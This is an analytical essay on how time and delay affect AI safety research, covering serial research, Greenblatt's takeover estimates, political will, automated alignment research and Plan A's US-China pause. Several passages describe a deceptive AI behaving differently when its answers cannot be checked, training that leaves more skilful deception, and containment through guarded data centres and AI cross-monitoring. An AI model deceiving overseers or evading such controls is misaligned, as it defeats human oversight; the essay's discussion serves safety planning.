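The limit on parallel work can change. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* proposes that useful research effort depends on the scarcer of two things: raw effort, or the "parallelization technology" for dividing the work, coordinating it and combining the results. Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project, are one example. They could help safety researchers, but they also help people making AI more capable.

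Safety researchers disagree about how much of their work is serial, meaning it must be done in sequence. Some think it is like improving language models, where one group can clean the data while another speeds up the code, and the gains multiply. Others think it has a hard central problem that nobody has solved, like designing a surgical robot without knowing which instruments it must hold or how far it must reach. The designers could improve every motor and still build the wrong robot. If safety research is like that, extra people will achieve little until someone solves the central problem, and calendar time is much more valuable.

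### Early time and late time

A year just before dangerous AI arrives may be worth more than a year now. Researchers will be able to experiment on models that closely resemble the dangerous ones, and more people and money will probably go into safety as the risk becomes obvious.

Slow progress now can also mean faster progress later. Suppose AI companies overlook a simple training method for a year. Meanwhile, chips improve, investment grows and more people learn to train models. When someone finds the method, companies can apply it to bigger models straight away and make up much of the delay. By the same reasoning, if AI jumps ahead by a year now, later progress would be slower than it would otherwise have been, so dangerous AI might arrive only half a year sooner.

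Let r be the fraction of a lost early year that researchers get back later, and let q be how many times as useful a late year is. They break even if

r × q = 1

Safety researchers who lose one year now and regain half a year later break even if a year of later work is twice as useful as a year of work now. If they regain only a quarter of a year, later work has to be four times as useful. Some researchers think most present safety work is worth less than a tenth as much as work done shortly before dangerous AI arrives, in which case regaining about five weeks would be enough.

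A disappointing year for AI progress can be much less valuable to safety researchers than it looks. If AI falls a year behind and later makes up half of that, researchers gain a year early on but lose half a year later. If the later time is twice as useful, they gain nothing overall.

The calculation doesn't show that faster progress is good for safety. One researcher who made it in 2023 thought that speeding up AI had probably become harmful around the time of GPT-3. The result depends on why progress was slow, because companies can catch up quickly if they missed an obvious idea but not if there is a shortage of chip factories.

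Reaching the late period sooner also removes some of the earlier years of safety research without making the late period any longer. That period will be hard to use well because companies will be under pressure to release their systems before less careful competitors do, and new safety researchers will have to learn the field in a hurry.

Even with a dangerous model to study, researchers may not know how to fix it. They might train away the visible signs of deception and leave a model that deceives people more skilfully. Or they might learn that the whole design is unsafe only when there is no time left to build another. Early research can help people choose a safer design. It also trains the people who will do the late research, so part of the high value of late time comes from earlier work.

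### What different levels of effort might achieve

Redwood Research's Greenblatt has tried to estimate how much safer AI would be if the world made a greater effort. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay by the head of the think tank CeSIA, summarises his estimates for a range of plans from D to A. Plan D is roughly today's world, in which perhaps ten people inside each company are trying to put safety measures in place. In Plan A, governments enforce a strong international agreement that slows AI development.

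Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A. He later raised the Plan A figure to about 19%, so the estimated reduction in risk from Plan D to Plan A fell from 84% to 58%.

These numbers are Greenblatt's judgement, and nobody has a way to measure them. According to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he was the second most accurate AI forecaster of 2025 out of 413 entries. That is a good reason to take his predictions about next year's models seriously, but a much weaker reason to trust his estimates of takeover, because there are no past takeovers to check them against. He has also revised the Plan A figure, which shows how uncertain such estimates are.

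The numbers also don't isolate the effect of time. The revised figure is for *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from AI Futures Project in which governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. If the delay caused the whole 26-percentage-point reduction in risk, each year would be worth 2.6 points on average. But the scenario also includes enforcement and governments that take the danger seriously, which would lower the risk even without a delay. A year gained only because AI progress was slower than expected would come without them, so it would probably be worth less.

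The CeSIA essay argues that lack of political will is now a bigger problem than lack of research, because AI companies are not using safety measures that already exist. SaferAI, which rates companies' safety practices, gives its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic. A company that adopted the best existing practices from across the industry would score 59%. The essay also quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who used to think that solving misalignment would take brilliant insights. He now thinks a list of about 40 measures, none of which seems very hard, would deal with much of the problem, but he has become far more pessimistic about how many of them companies have the time or willingness to carry out.

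A less hurried company could do more of the 40 things, but slower AI progress may not make companies less hurried. They hurry mainly because they are competing, and if progress slows for everyone, each company still has to worry about falling behind the others. Shlegeris's remark about time may therefore not support the hopeful argument.

A company could adopt all the existing measures and still score only 59%, which is the case against relying on them. The essay concedes that nobody knows how to reliably make a superintelligence pursue the goals people intend. Its author also warns that he has a stake in the argument, because his think tank does the kind of advocacy he wants more of.

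More time could still help by letting political support grow. The essay reports that 40 members of the US Congress had publicly discussed AGI or the loss of control over AI, and that the number was doubling about every 5.5 months. If that continued, a majority of the 535 members would have done so about 15 months later, in the autumn of 2027. An extra year at that rate would multiply the number by 4.5, unless it was already close to the size of Congress. The author doubts that this trend is as reliable as METR's, and talking about a problem takes much less support than passing a law. He counts only about three members who have done much more than talk, and mentions senators who introduced bills.

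Congress might act too late if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project now expects. The essay predicts that AI will speed up technical research but not the slow process of getting people to agree, so political agreement could become even more of a bottleneck as research gets faster.

### Whether AI can do the safety research

If AI can do safety research, a short period just before dangerous AI arrives could be worth many years of human work. The benefit depends on whether AI speeds up safety research more than capability research. If it makes safety research *a* times as fast and capability research *b* times as fast, the amount of safety research done before a given milestone changes by a factor of *a*/*b*.

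In the earlier example, doubling the pace of capability research cut the wait for a milestone from four years to two. If AI also makes safety research 1.5 times as fast, researchers will do three years' worth of work before the milestone, instead of the four they would have done without any speedup. If it makes safety research three times as fast, they will do six years' worth.

Serial research makes this harder. The three-stage project would have to fit into two years. If AI could do half the work in each stage ten times as fast, the project would take 20 months and finish in time. If AI could speed up only 30% of each stage by the same factor, the project would take 26 months and miss the deadline.

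Safety research may benefit less from AI, because AI does best when a computer can check its answers, and much safety research has no such check. Models failed to design useful evaluations in METR's November tests, which is a bad sign because designing evaluations is an important part of safety research. But AI may do better at running experiments that people have designed.

People may also fail to notice when AI does the research badly. Critics of automated safety research worry about "slop", meaning results that look fine on a quick review but are wrong. A safety method might work on today's models but fail on the much more powerful ones it was meant for. To hand over the research safely, people would have to recognise such results and make sure the AI's successors stayed aligned too. The critics think anyone who could do this would already have solved the hardest part of alignment.

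Others reply that people don't have to check every result. They could test an AI's honesty and judgment on questions whose answers they can check, then trust it with safety research if it did well enough. But this assumes that the AI behaves the same way when nobody can check its answers, and a deceptive AI would have good reason not to.

Plan A tries to avoid the problem by containing the AI. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that governments would stop raising AI's abilities in the mid-2030s, when it would be about as capable as the most brilliant people. Millions or even billions of these AIs would then work on alignment inside guarded data centres, with network connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious behaviour and report it to people.

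The AIs' early research would aim to make them trustworthy enough for harder research. If that worked, they could do tens of billions of researcher-years of alignment work. Alexander says that none of these precautions would contain a superintelligence, so the plan only works if AI stays below that level for years. In a fast takeoff without an agreement, AI might stay below it for only a few months, which could be too short even for billions of researchers if the work had to be done one step at a time.

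### A delay that someone chooses

A delay that exists only in a forecast can disappear when the forecast changes. Suppose a researcher started a three-year project in October 2026 because Lifland then expected a superhuman AI researcher around 2030. A month later, Lifland's median was 2027. She could no longer count on most of the time she had planned for, although only the evidence had changed.

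A deliberate delay differs from one caused by slow progress because people can keep defending it. It can also add time when researchers most need it. Plan A's long pause comes when AI is powerful enough to be informative and useful, whereas a year of disappointing progress now mainly adds time before AI reaches that point.

The AI Futures Project calls its plan a recommendation, not a prediction. According to *Introducing Plan A*, it would work as follows:

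1. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Few companies can design or make them, so this is relatively easy.
2. They trace the existing chips, using sales records and the enormous power consumption of large data centres. The plan's authors estimate that this would find 98.5% of them.
3. They move these chips to data centres that both countries can inspect. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready.
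4. They set a limit on AI's abilities and raise it for both countries at the same time.

The countries don't have to trust each other, since each can check what the other is doing. But the delay cannot last indefinitely. Agreements break down, and Alexander points out that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The United States or China could also hide the remaining 1.5% of its chips and use them to train a dangerous military AI, though by the plan's estimate this would take somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms would eventually make dangerous AI cheap enough to train in secret almost anywhere.

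Alexander adds that a world without advanced AI still faces nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which AI might help prevent. As alignment research reduces the danger from AI, these other dangers make up more of the total risk. He concludes that the delay should last decades at most, so even a deliberate delay has to produce results within that time.

The plan also needs an agreement between the United States and China by 2029. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that politicians would connect AI with China the way the plan requires. He thought a government that really believed in superintelligence would be more likely to take over the AI companies. A more basic objection is that 2029 may be too late if superhuman AI researchers arrive in 2027.

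In 2026, people inside and outside AI companies called for a slowdown. In a statement Wiblin cites, more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies asked for an international effort to build the technical and political tools to control the speed of AI development. After METR's November report, Lifland and his colleagues urged an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. Paul Christiano, who thought AI might take over within 6 to 12 months, called for a pause until alignment and security were much better.

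OpenAI's slowdown that summer shows how little time one company may gain by acting alone. Its first warning about Astra came 27 days before the model's release. A delay of that length can help with security work that many people can do at once, but not much with research whose stages take a year each. If a company stops for longer, its competitors may overtake it.

### Planning for an uncertain date

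A safety researcher who assumes there is plenty of time may start a long project and have nothing useful when dangerous AI arrives. But a research group that always believes it has two years left could spend a decade on one-year projects and never do the foundational work it had time for.

Wrongly expecting dangerous AI to arrive early is easier to correct than wrongly expecting it to arrive late. A group that prepared for an early arrival will have lost some time but can still change its plans, while a group that prepared only for a late arrival may have no time left to change them. It can therefore be right to give early arrival high priority even if late arrival is more likely.

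A safety plan also depends on having enough time, a condition people often leave out when they judge it. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* says that Google's safety plan of April 2025 depends on at least eight conditions and fails if any one of them is false. If each had an independent 90% chance of being true, the plan would have only a 43% chance of working. The essay recommends plans that can succeed in several ways. Three independent approaches with a 40% chance each would give a 78% chance that at least one worked. But if all three needed three years of research and dangerous AI arrived in two, they would all fail, so the approaches should also differ in how long they take.

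Suppose a team can work on short-term measures that take a year, such as better monitoring, or on research that takes three years. This table uses invented numbers to show how many percentage points each plan takes off the risk of a catastrophe, depending on when dangerous AI arrives. If the team splits its people between the two, it gets a little less from each.

| Plan | AI arrives in 18 months | In 3.5 years | In 6 years |
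|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term measures only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Long research only | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Short-term measures first, then long research | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Both from the start | 3 | 13 | 13 |

If the team knew AI would arrive in 18 months, or knew it would arrive in six years, it would do better to start with the short-term measures. But if it does that and AI arrives in three and a half years, it loses nine points because the long research is unfinished. If it does both from the start, it never scores more than three points below the best plan for the date. This is because extra people can't speed up the serial stages, so the team loses little by putting only some of its members on them, but may lose the whole result by starting them a year late.
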